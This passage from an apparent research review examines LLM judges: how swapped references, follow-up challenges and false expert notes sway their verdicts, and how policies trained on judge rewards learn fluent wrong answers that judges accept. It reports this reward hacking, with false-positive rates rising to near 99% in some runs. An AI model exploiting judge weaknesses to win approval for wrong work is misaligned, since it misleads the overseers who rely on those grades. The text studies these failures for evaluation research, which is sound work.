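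Three further comparisons vary the judge's knowledge. In one, the researchers replaced references that named a person with one of the 50 people in PopQA with the most Wikipedia views or one of the 50 with the fewest. RPAG was much larger with the famous names for every judge. A model probably has enough information about Dwayne Johnson to rule him out as the star of *The Elephant Man*, but it may have none about an obscure person whom the reference gives as somebody's father. So a judge's resistance to a wrong reference depends on how confidently it can dismiss that reference, as well as on its knowledge of the true answer.

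The FreshQA results, broken down by freshness label, support the same conclusion. The gap was small for facts that change quickly and larger for facts that never change. Models presumably hold weaker beliefs about facts that change quickly, though the two groups of questions may also differ in other ways.

Most judges had larger gaps on SciQ than on PopQA, which fits the same explanation but is harder to interpret. Most PopQA questions are "who" questions, so any name makes a grammatical and fairly sensible key. On SciQ, a random swap can produce a nonsensical key, which a judge may treat as a misprint even if it has no firm belief about the answer.

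In the last comparison, the researchers chose questions on which the judge's answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. RPAG fell almost to zero. The researchers take this as evidence that judges grade reliably when the reference matches their own answer.

The result also limits that explanation. On these questions, the original reference conflicted with the judge's answer. If any disagreement made a judge ignore the reference, accuracy should have been lower with the original reference, and the gap well below zero. If accuracy was high with both references, as the researchers' interpretation implies, then the judges also followed a reference that contradicted their own answer. They may have done so because models tend to be unsure of answers they get wrong, or because some of the disagreements were slight. In one example, the original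 reference is "separationism" and GPT-4o's answer is "secularism".

This case is the closest to the false acceptance described earlier, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct key. The near-zero gap suggests that false acceptance is less common than the random-swap results imply. The paper doesn't break down this test by pairing, so readers can't calculate how often a judge accepted its own wrong answer.

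Beliefs can also affect judges that have no reference. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models rate the rhetorical quality of 27,756 arguments covering subjective, harmful and false claims. The models rated a bare assertion that agreed with their training above a well-crafted argument that contradicted it, even when told to judge rhetoric alone. The researchers attribute 88% of the failures to higher ratings for claims that the model already favoured. Good rhetoric may therefore have little influence on topics where training has instilled a firm position. However, these beliefs are partly values, so the result may not carry over to answers such as sums or dates.

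### Judges that follow a wrong reference

*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. Its judges check tool calls, the structured requests that an AI agent sends to other software. For example, a judge might have to decide whether the vehicle ID in a call to a car-rental service is correct. In the basic set-up, the judge sees the user's request and recent tool results but no reference answer. The paper uses "reference" for any text in the input that states what the value should be.

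They tested seven judges: five open language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and two scoring models, CLM and Jev, which return a probability instead of text. To make the judges comparable, they set each one's acceptance threshold, τ, so that it accepted 80% of all correct values. They then compared correct values according to where each value came from, p:

Gap_τ(p) = A_τ(visible) − A_τ(p)

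The derivation gap is A_τ(visible), the share of correct values accepted when the value appears in the request or tool results shown to the judge, minus A_τ(p), the share accepted when the value comes from source p. On one benchmark, the gap was between 56 and 81 points for values in parts of earlier tool results that were missing from the judge's input. In one example, the correct vehicle ID appeared at character 2,946 of a search result that had been cut after 1,000 characters.

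Missing information does not fully explain the derivation gap. On another benchmark, some correct values were defaults that the user had not mentioned but that the judge could see in the function's description, and the gap was still 14 to 51 points.

In a controlled test, the researchers moved the correct value into a list with seven wrong ones and varied whether the cut removed it. They measured AUROC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct value above a random wrong one, so 50% is chance. AUROC was between 92% and nearly 100% when the correct value was visible, but fell to between 40% and 49% when the cut removed it and left a wrong value in view.

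They built DEREF to supply the missing reference. A separate model reads the full history without seeing the proposed value, then writes down the expected value and its source for the judge. DEREF raised AUROC by 1.4 to 22.1 points for all four judges in the main experiments on all three benchmarks.

A candidate can influence the reference if the model that writes the reference sees the candidate first. On the car-rental benchmark, DEREF hid the proposed value from that model and named the wrong value under test as the expected one for 1.1% of wrong values. The rate rose to 6.6% when the model could see the proposed value.

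In the swap test, Ma and colleagues took references that named the correct value, replaced that value with a wrong one, and left the rest of the text unchanged. On two benchmarks, where the wrong values came from real models' mistakes, judges accepted correct values 15 to 57 points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often.

For example, a user asks for an alarm at 5 in the afternoon. The correct value is 17:00, but the altered reference gives 15:00 while still quoting the user's words. All four judges accepted 17:00 and rejected 15:00 with the original reference, then did the reverse with the altered one. The researchers drew this extreme case from the only 14 items, out of 749, on which all four judges reversed both verdicts.

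The judges also did not follow the altered references completely. AUROC fell from at least 92% with the original references to between 43% and 78% with the altered ones. A judge that followed the altered references completely would nearly always score the wrong value above the correct one, which would push AUROC towards zero.

### Whether belief explains the difference

The obvious explanation for the studies' differing results is that judges follow a reference unless their training strongly favors a different answer. Training covers a lot of school science, but it gives a model no reason to expect a search to return one vehicle ID rather than another.

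The two studies also conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, a wrong reference made judges reject right answers. On SciQ, GPT-4o accepted only 14.5% of true answers when the random reference contradicted them. The studies differ on whether judges also accept a wrong answer that matches the reference. The tool-call judges often did, whereas GPT-4o did so only 14% of the time with random swaps on SciQ. With plausible swaps, the results were much closer to those for tool calls. GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of these wrong answers, and most of the other judges accepted more than 80%.

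The tool-call data only partly support the explanation from belief, if we treat a judge's verdict without a reference as its prior belief. These beliefs did not strongly protect judges from a wrong reference. On the same two benchmarks, acceptance of correct values that the judges had accepted without a reference still fell by 11 to 54 points, almost as much as for all correct values. Acceptance of wrong values that they had previously rejected rose by 11 to 51 points. In the alarm example, Jev gave 17:00 a probability of 0.98 and 15:00 a probability of 0.06 without a reference, but 0.41 and 0.97 with the wrong one.

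The third benchmark fits the explanation better. Its wrong values came from simple rules, such as changing a year, and the judges accepted at most 11% of them without a reference. A reference that named the wrong value raised acceptance of that value by no more than 20 points, but it lowered three judges' acceptance of correct values by 26 to 73 points. As with GPT-4o on SciQ, the wrong reference reduced acceptance of right answers more than it increased acceptance of wrong answers that the judges had good reason to reject.

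So the strength of a judge's belief probably matters, but the data don't fit a simple rule that judges follow the reference unless they know it is wrong. A yes-or-no verdict is also a crude measure of belief, because it treats a judge that gives a value a probability of 0.51 the same as one that gives it 0.98.

The form of the reference may explain some of the rest. Lee and colleagues gave judges only an answer, while the altered DEREF references kept their explanation of where the value supposedly came from. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) tested open models on tasks in which the supplied text conflicted with what the models had learned. Adding an explanation or repeating the supplied information made models rely more on that text, which helped on tasks that needed only the text but hurt on tasks that needed the model's own knowledge.

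The finding could apply to either side of a grading prompt. A reason attached to the reference may make the judge follow it more closely, but the candidate's rationale is also supplied text and may compete with it. Sun and colleagues warn that these effects can bias LLM judges, although their result about rationales does not test whether a judge can be persuaded against a correct reference. Giving judges the same swapped references with and without a reason would show how much the reason adds to the reference's influence.

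The two studies also used different models. Ma and colleagues tested no frontier models as judges, and their language models produced no reasoning before answering in the swap test. GPT-5 followed swapped references almost perfectly on factual questions, which shows that a judge able to answer a question correctly can still grade by a wrong reference.

Evidence from other settings also suggests that judges readily reject a right answer when something in the prompt counts against it. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) includes 26 answers that the benchmark marked wrong because its references were incomplete, although human annotators considered them correct. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. In a case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access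 to the system it was grading confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied, but still marked the run as failed after receiving a false note from a supposed expert.

### Answers that resemble a correct reference

A correct reference can also mislead a judge if a bad response resembles it. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 1,056 pairs of responses to varied tasks and had a model rewrite the worse response in each pair to exploit its resemblance to the reference. The judge scored each response, and the table shows how often it scored the better one higher.

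| Judge | Original pairs, without → with reference | Altered pairs, without → with reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% → 70.6% | 56.7% → 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2% → 74.0% | 59.7% → 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% → 72.9% | 64.3% → 59.8% |
| o4-mini | 73.6% → 76.3% | 64.9% → 63.9% |

The reference raised all six judges' accuracy on the original pairs and lowered it on the rewritten ones. Li and colleagues emphasise that it hurt reasoning models more, and DeepSeek-R1 did lose 4.5 points, but the other judges lost between 0.2 and 1.7 points, which is small for a set of this size. Rewriting the pairs lowered accuracy more than the reference did, by 6 to 11 points even when the judges had no reference.

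A test on competition mathematics is closer to the problem of persuasive rationales. The judge had the official solution and had to find the error in a faulty one. The researchers then rewrote the faulty solution in the style of the official one, trying to keep its content the same. In 55% of cases, GPT-4o-mini no longer found an error it had previously located, compared with 8% for unaltered solutions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was less affected on this test, with figures of 32% and 8%.

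The wording of a faulty solution can therefore hide an error from a judge that holds a correct worked solution. But locating an error is harder than comparing two final answers, and a judge that misses the faulty step may still detect that the results differ. The main results also don't include the rewritten solutions judged without the official solution, so part of the effect may come from the more polished style. The model that rewrote the solutions could see the reference, which whoever writes an ordinary candidate cannot, although a model trained against such a judge might learn the general style of its answer keys.

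## Experiments that tell the judge its verdict or reference is mistaken

A candidate could claim that the reference is wrong instead of imitating it. None of the experiments below tests this directly. Two present the judge with objections to a verdict it has already given, and one presents a claim that contradicts the conclusion the judge's own evidence supports. The effect of disputing a correct reference has to be inferred from these results.

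When someone disputes its verdict, a judge without a reference has only its earlier reasoning to review. A judge that has queried a database can look at the rows again. A judge with a reference can compare the answer with the reference again, but this doesn't help if it comes to believe that the reference is wrong.

### Challenges after the verdict

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as judges. The judges had no reference answers and decided, for example, whether a response was safe, whether a text was toxic, or whether a model had written it. After each verdict, the researchers challenged the judge for up to ten turns.

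The table shows the share of verdicts that differed from the original after the first and the tenth challenge. Some judges gave one of two verdicts, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and others gave a score from 1 to 5. A change in score generally counts only if it is at least two points.

| Challenge | Two-way verdict: first → tenth | Score from 1 to 5: first → tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% → 26.7% | 0.5% → 12.3% |
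| Counterargument | 19.4% → 24.0% | 5.8% → 10.0% |
| Counterargument credited to an expert | 21.5% → 26.0% | 6.2% → 12.7% |
| Three reviewers who all disagree | 32.3% → 43.5% | 22.0% → 39.6% |
| A rotation of the four above | 21.7% → 37.1% | 8.5% → 23.7% |
| Another model that adapts its arguments | 30.5% → 54.5% | 10.2% → 44.5% |

When nobody challenged the judges, trivial changes such as repeating the prompt altered only 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Crediting an argument to an expert added less than three points. The three reviewers had more effect, but they gave three arguments instead of one, so the result doesn't show that the consensus itself was persuasive.

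Judges that gave scores seem much steadier at first than those that gave two-way verdicts, partly because a move from 4 to 3 doesn't count as a change. But their scores drifted over the ten turns, and against the three reviewers they ended up almost as changeable as the two-way judges. Two-way verdicts changed more often towards the strict side, such as "unsafe", while scores changed more often towards the lenient side.

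The paper's summary gives higher figures of 25–71% for scripted challenges and 62–91% for the adaptive model. The first range matches the lowest and highest task averages for two-way verdicts against the three reviewers, and the second matches the lowest and highest averages across all tasks for the adaptive model. The second range counts a verdict as changed if any one of three persuading models succeeded. The researchers also chose borderline items for most tasks. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, the three reviewers changed 16% of two-way verdicts, compared with 29% on the borderline sample.

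### Whether the changes are worse than chance

Five of the six datasets have labels, so the researchers could check which changes were harmful, moving the verdict away from the correct label. The share of harmful changes was between 56% and 63% under the scripted challenges and 70% with the adaptive model. *Jagged Judges* concludes that challenging a judge nearly always makes it less accurate.

For two-way verdicts, this is true whenever more than half of the changes are harmful. If a quarter of the verdicts change and 60% of those changes are harmful, accuracy falls by 15 − 10 = 5 points. But the judge may still be better than chance at choosing which verdicts to give up. Let A be the judge's starting accuracy, f_R the share of its right verdicts that change, and f_W the share of its wrong verdicts that change. The harmful share of all changes is then

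s = A f_R / [A f_R + (1 − A) f_W]

If the judge changes verdicts at random, f_R equals f_W, and s equals A. For a judge that starts out 80% right, 80% of its changes would then be harmful. If only 60% were harmful, it would be changing wrong verdicts at about 2.7 times the rate of right ones. For a judge that starts out 60% right, 60% harmful changes would be no better than chance.

*Jagged Judges* doesn't compare the harmful shares with the judges' starting accuracy, so the 56–63% could mean either of these things. The judges probably started well below their usual accuracy because of the borderline items.

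### Which answer the challenge supports

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) does give the judges' starting accuracy. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both chose the better of two responses to each of 100 prompts, again without a reference. Repeating the question changed 2 of the 200 choices, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. The researchers then challenged each choice by expressing doubt, citing experts or giving reasons, always in favour of the response the judge had rejected. The judges switched 49% of the time overall and 74% when the challenge cited experts.

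Human preferences were available for 86 of the pairs, and the judges' first choices agreed with them 68% of the time. The judges switched away from 45% of the choices that agreed and 54% of those that did not, which is slightly better than switching at random. Because most first choices had agreed, 64% of the switches were still harmful, and agreement fell.

Dutta and Moharir also ran a second protocol, in which they picked the response each challenge would support without regard to the judge's choice. About half of the challenges therefore supported the response the judge had already chosen. Under this protocol, the judges switched only 19.4% of the time, and 31.7% when the challenge cited experts.

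In the first protocol, every switch is a move to the challenger's side, so it can't distinguish a judge that follows the challenger from one that wavers whenever anybody questions it. The second protocol can, because a judge that follows the challenger will move towards the response the challenger supports, while one that wavers will also abandon choices that the challenger supports.

The judges switched 19.4% of the time overall, and the share of their choices that matched the response supported by the challenge slipped from 51.3% to 49.4%. Together, these figures imply that the judges switched about 18% of the time when the challenge opposed their choice and about 21% of the time when it supported it. If they had switched 49% of the time when opposed and never when supported, the overall rate would have been about 24%, not far from the actual rate, but the share of choices matching the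 supported response would have risen to about 75%.

In the second protocol, the judges wavered without following the challenger. The wording may be partly responsible. Dutta and Moharir describe the expert challenge as reporting disagreement, which could make a judge doubt its choice even when the expert favoured the same response. A challenge that opposes the judge's choice should have the same effect in both protocols, but it overturned 49% of choices in the first and only about 18% in the second. The choice of target can't explain that difference, so something else probably differed between the two runs.

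The effect on rankings also depends on the protocol. When the researchers ranked the systems by the judges' choices, the first protocol changed the rank of six of eight systems, while the second, with all the challenges pooled, changed none of six. In a further test, 59 choices each faced three challenges in a row. The share that differed from the original choice was 10% after the expression of doubt, 39% after the challenge citing experts, and 19% after the challenge giving reasons, so many of the switches were temporary.

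A test of disputed references needs a similar precaution, which is why the design described earlier includes true objections as well as false ones.

### An expert's note against the judge's own evidence

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, the judge has no reference answer, but it can run code, query databases and read files to decide whether an AI agent completed a task. Separate checking programs supply the true verdict. The researchers ran each judge three times on every item and took the majority verdict. They then added a note that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict, and ran the judge three more times. Unlike the challenges above, this note comes before the judge has given a verdict in that run.

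After reading the expert's note, Claude Opus 4.7 overturned 36% to 48% of its correct verdicts, depending on which of the five datasets was used, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 overturned 3% to 27%. Averaged across judges and datasets, the judges overturned 31% of correct verdicts after the expert's note and 11% after a weaker note from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work.

The published counts allow a comparison with chance.

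| Judge | Right without the note | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Harmful share of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38.4% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 10.7% | 32.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 23.9% | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28.4% | 41.5% | 62.0% |

If the judges had changed verdicts at random, the last column would equal the first. It is lower for all four, so they gave up wrong verdicts more readily than right ones. But they didn't necessarily examine the note's claim carefully. A panel of models compared the runs and attributed only a third of the corrections to a new and decisive check. In 29% of the corrections, the judge had adopted the note's verdict, which happened to be right.

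Overall, Sonnet 4.6 ended up about as accurate as it began, while Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 62.3%. These totals apply only to a note that always contradicts the judge. A note whose writer didn't know the judge's verdict would often agree with it and presumably do less damage.

Only notes that falsely report success matter for false acceptances. They led Opus 4.7 to accept 25% of the failed runs it would otherwise have rejected, whereas notes that falsely reported failure led it to reject 43% of the successful runs it would otherwise have accepted. False reports of failure also had more effect on four of the five datasets. The exception was a set of software repairs, where false reports of success overturned 36% of correct verdicts and false reports of failure overturned 21%.

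In 75% of Opus 4.7's harmful changes, the panel found that the judge had investigated about as thoroughly as before and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note, so missing evidence does not explain most of its errors. In another case the paper describes, a museum lists an instrument as an erhu, the agent called it a huqin, the family the erhu belongs to, and the judge had to decide whether the names matched. Without the note, the judge accepted the agent's work in two of three runs. With a note reporting failure, it found the same facts and rejected the work in all three.

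### From the verdict to the reference

A reference answer is also a kind of evidence, so these results give some reason to think a judge could abandon a correct one. But a complaint from the candidate would probably sway the judge less than an expert's note would.

The effect of a challenge depends partly on where it appears in the conversation. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models endorse a counterargument more often when a user raises it as a follow-up than when the models see both arguments at once. A candidate's complaint normally reaches the judge in the same prompt as the reference, so the judge has no earlier verdict to retract. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a note in the middle of the agent's record had about half the effect of one in the judge's instructions.

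The judge's response to a complaint also depends on its stated source. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 a list of seven to nine possible errors and asked which ones a failed run contained. They then added notes asserting that the run contained these errors. When the note cited a domain expert, the judge marked 80% of the errors it had previously left unmarked. This fell to 62% when the note named no source and to 38% when it cited an earlier LLM judge. A candidate's complaint may also carry less weight than an expert's, because the candidate is usually a language model too and its own answer is being judged.

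Kim and Khashabi found that detailed reasoning makes a rebuttal more persuasive even when its conclusion is wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* showed that judges also tend to override a swapped reference that conflicts with their parametric knowledge. Telling a judge that its verdict or reference is mistaken may therefore work best when the complaint agrees with an error the judge would have made anyway.

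A judge's steadiness in one kind of test is a poor guide to its steadiness in another. GPT-5 followed swapped references almost perfectly, but in *Jagged Judges* it kept only 42% of its verdicts on average, the lowest of the nine judges. The reference may have steadied it in the swapped-reference test, but the tasks were also very different, and *Jagged Judges* ran GPT-5 with reasoning turned off.

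A bare claim that the reference is wrong therefore probably has little effect on a capable judge when the two answers clearly differ. The effect could be larger when the claim comes with a plausible reason or when it is debatable whether the answers match, but measuring how much larger would require a direct test.

### When the reference is wrong

A judge that ignored every complaint would also make mistakes, because some references are wrong. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to the research institute Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to the website systems-analysis.ru.

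Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the update and that the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. Scores would be expected to rise if the old version had marked some right answers wrong. The audit's fixes covered the wording of problems as well as how answers are checked, so the share of wrong reference answers may be well below 42%.

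How often a candidate is right when it disagrees with the reference depends on two error rates. Let e be the share of references that are wrong and a the share of questions that the candidate answers correctly. Suppose that the errors are independent, and that a wrong candidate never happens to give the same wrong answer as a faulty reference. The two then agree only when both are right, so

P(candidate right, given that they disagree) = e a / [1 − a(1 − e)]

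The table gives two examples for 1,000 questions.

| | 2% of references wrong, candidate 80% accurate | 10% of references wrong, candidate 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reference is right | 196 | 45 |
| Only the candidate is right | 16 | 95 |
| Both are wrong | 4 | 5 |
| All disagreements | 216 | 145 |
| Candidate right when they disagree | 7% | 66% |

When the candidate and the reference disagree, the candidate is more likely to be right if e is greater than 1 − a, that is, if the reference is wrong more often than the candidate. As models improve, an answer key that was once good enough can become less accurate than the models it is used to grade.

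The benchmark score doesn't show when this has happened. The 95% accurate candidate would score 85.5% against the faulty key. A candidate that is right 85.5% of the time would get the same score against a perfect key, but all its disagreements with the key would be its own mistakes. Somebody has to check the key to tell these situations apart.

The errors are probably not independent either, because both the people who write references and the models that answer the questions make more mistakes on hard questions. If the 95% accurate candidate is right on only 60% of the questions with faulty references, its chance of being right in a disagreement falls from 66% to 55%. On easy questions with good references, the chance can be very low. It was about 2% among the accepted "wrong" answers that Wang read.

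### How much a dispute is worth

Suppose that the candidate disagrees with the reference and also claims that the reference is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the judge should multiply the odds that the candidate is right by

L = P(claim, given that the candidate is right) / P(claim, given that the candidate is wrong)

where both probabilities are for cases in which the two answers disagree. In the first example, the odds before the claim are 16 to 200, or 0.08. To make them even, L would have to be 12.5, so the candidate would have to make the claim 12.5 times as often when it is right as when it is wrong.

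Candidates are unlikely to be so selective. A candidate usually writes its response without seeing the reference, so it can't check whether the two answers differ. A model that hasn't detected its own mistake also has the same grounds for defending its answer as a model that is right. If a judge tends to accept such claims, training on its verdicts rewards a model for making them in every response, which would bring L down to 1. Even with L = 2, the candidate's chance of being right rises only from 7% to 14%.

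A reason that the judge can check is more useful, because the check adds evidence. Suppose the judge redoes the calculation and gets the candidate's answer 90% of the time when the candidate is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. Then L is 9, and a check that agrees with the candidate raises the chance that the candidate is right from 7% to 42%, which is still less than half. Two independent checks that agree would raise it to 87%, but a second attempt by the same judge is not independent if it sees the same rationale.

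When a candidate disputes the reference, an easy check can show which is right. If the key to the pictures problem listed 31 and the candidate pointed out that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41, a judge that can add reliably would have good reason to think the key was wrong. For a research-level mathematics problem, the judge's own check may be less reliable than the reference.

In the second example, a candidate that disagrees with the key is probably right, even before the judge considers its argument. A judge that accepted every such answer would give the right verdict 95% of the time, compared with 90.5% if it followed the key. But because it would also accept answers that match the key, it would accept every answer, and its verdicts would no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Making the judge more independent is no substitute for correcting a key with that many errors.

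In most cases, then, the judge should base its verdict on the reference and separately flag any item where it finds a specific, checkable reason to doubt the key. The flags help the people who maintain the key decide where to look first, since in the first example they would have to read 216 disagreements to find the 16 in which the candidate was right.

If they confirm an error, they can correct the key for every candidate at once. A judge that overruled the key only when a candidate disputed it would give two models different verdicts for the same answer.

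## Training runs in which the judge supplies the reward

The judge's decisions don't affect the candidates in a fixed test, but in training each update makes the policy more likely to write responses like those the judge accepted. The false-positive rate can therefore rise a long way during a run even if the judge never changes.

Suppose that 1% of a policy's wrong answers share a feature that always makes the judge accept them, and that the judge accepts 2% of the others. On a fixed test, the judge's false-positive rate would be about 3%. Now suppose each training step multiplies the odds that a wrong answer has the feature by e^(0.1 × 0.98), where 0.98 is the difference between the two acceptance rates and 0.1 sets the speed of learning. The odds start at 1 to 99 and become even after ln(99) / 0.098, or about 47 steps. The false-positive rate is then 51%, and after 100 steps it is above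 99%. The rate rises because training makes the feature more common, even though nobody designed it and the judge's verdict on any given text stays the same.

Errors that don't depend on the text do not spread like this. If a judge errs at random, the average reward for right answers exceeds the average for wrong ones by

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

where FNR is the rate of false rejections. A judge that accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones gives them average rewards of 0.4 and 0.8, so training still favours right answers, only more slowly. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Lv in which flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on competition mathematics only from 75.9% to 72.0%, although another model collapsed at 30%. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira, by contrast, a false acceptance tied to a single keyword cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

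### Convincing wrong answers without a reference

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on its own verdicts. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and judged them without a reference answer. When it accepted one answer and rejected another, training raised the probability of the accepted one relative to the rejected one. A hidden program compared the final answers with the answer key, but training did not use its results.

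On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In one of the three runs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%, while the share of right answers it accepted stayed at about 96%. These rates imply that training reduced discriminability (d') from about 1.4 to 0.5, whereas adding explanations in Cai and colleagues' experiments left d' roughly unchanged.

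Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, the judge could have become more lenient during training. Zhou therefore had the model from before training judge the new answers to 128 of the questions, and its false-positive rate still rose from 0.65 to 0.89. Another control rewarded exact matches with the key instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy then rose by 0.03, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than the earlier ones, so the model had not learned to win approval by writing longer answers.

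Selection alone can produce a similar effect. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then kept the one the judge preferred. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 0.20 with one program to 0.59 with 16, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

### How wide the gap can grow

If a is the policy's accuracy, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth is

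gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR ≤ 1 − a

With an accuracy of 0.20, the gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed 0.80, and Zhou measured 0.735. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but if the *a* in it is the current accuracy, it must hold, because no pass rate can exceed 1. The experiment does show that training came close to the bound.

Zhou kept accuracy low by requiring a short structured answer with the model's reasoning mode turned off, which left a large share of wrong answers for training to work on. When Qwen3 models could reason first, they answered 76% to 88% of questions correctly, and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, where the model was right 89% of the time, the pass rate was slightly below the accuracy.

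A judge can be unreliable even when the gap is small. In one run with reasoning, the gap was 0.09, but the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers after training. The suppressed reasoning limits how far the headline gap applies to ordinary models, but a judge like this one would still accept about half of the wrong answers that remain.

Training doesn't always have this effect, either. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, only three of five runs raised the pass rate, from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86, with no significant change in accuracy. The effect was also weaker with Llama 3.1 8B, whose judge had accepted only 13% of the model's wrong answers at the start.

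### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Wang, whose runs produced the solution that gave 31 instead of 41, used separate judges that stayed fixed during training. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K with GRPO against eight judges, in 12 policy-judge pairs. None of the judges had a reference answer. For each pair, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start.

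To compare judges that began with different error rates, Wang uses the fooled fraction:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR₀ is the false-positive rate before training, so h is 0 if the rate doesn't change and 1 if the judge ends up accepting every wrong answer. For the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the rate rose from 0.265 to 0.86, which gives h = 0.595 / 0.735, or about 0.81. The table shows this pair and six others. The later false-positive rate and h are averages over steps 101 to 150, and accuracy is measured on 200 held-out problems.

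| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC at start | False-positive rate | h | Policy's accuracy, step 0 → 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 43% → 99% | 0.99 | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 33% → 30% |
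| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 22% → 54% | 0.41 | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |

AUC is the same measure as the AUROC reported for the tool-call experiments. Across all 12 pairs, h ranged from 0.37 to 0.99 and had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC, so better judges tended to be fooled less. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.94 to −0.14 and is probably too narrow, because the pairs share judges and policies. AUC is only a rough guide to how much a judge will be fooled, since the Qwen 3B and Llama 8B judges had almost the same AUC but ended with h at 0.82 and 0.67.

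Wang also tested the idea that a judge fails faster when the policy is closer to it in ability. In one comparison, the judge closer in ability to its policy failed more slowly. The stronger 1.5B policy took about 90 steps to bring the 7B judge to h = 0.5, while the 0.5B policy took about 26 steps against the 3B judge. Twelve pairs are too few to separate the effect of the judge's quality from the effect of the difference in ability.

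None of the 12 pairs of policy and judge gained more than four points of held-out accuracy, averaged over runs. A developer watching only the training samples would have missed this, because accuracy on those samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairs. Wang examined four of the rising pairs and found that the main change was that sampling had become less random. For the 1.5B policy and the 3B judge, accuracy rose by 23 points on random samples but by only 3.5 points when the policy gave its most probable answer, and the smaller rise could be noise.

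Wang tested whether the recipe could improve these policies at all by rewarding correct final answers instead of the judge's approval. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points of accuracy, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6, so the judge's reward explains this policy's lack of progress. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its flat accuracy under the better judges is not evidence against them. However, the falls to 2% and 9% under the weakest judges are hard to explain except by those judges' rewards.

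The wrong answers that the judge accepted contained ordinary mistakes. Of 220 that Wang and an AI agent read, 127 first went wrong in setting up the problem, 54 in arithmetic and 28 in misreading a quantity. The accepted answers were fluent and usually shorter than the wrong answers the judge rejected.

The policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had at most 8 billion and could not reason before replying. A larger policy would get more of these problems right, leaving fewer chances to exploit the judge, but its remaining errors might be harder to detect. The only judge smaller than its policy solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the runs also provide little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the models they grade.

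### Whether learned errors fool other judges

If a policy had learned only one judge's quirks, a second judge would catch its errors. Zhou had other models grade Qwen3-4B's wrong answers from before and after training. The last column shows the result of applying Wang's formula to Zhou's rates.

| Judge, without a reference | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | h |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 0.73 |
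| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all agreeing | 43.8% → 55.2% | 0.20 |

The panel of three model families accepted 55% of the errors after training, up from 44% before. The table comes from a single run, and the average over three runs was 65% after training. Training against the panel itself didn't help, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that reward, went from accepting 56% to 85%.

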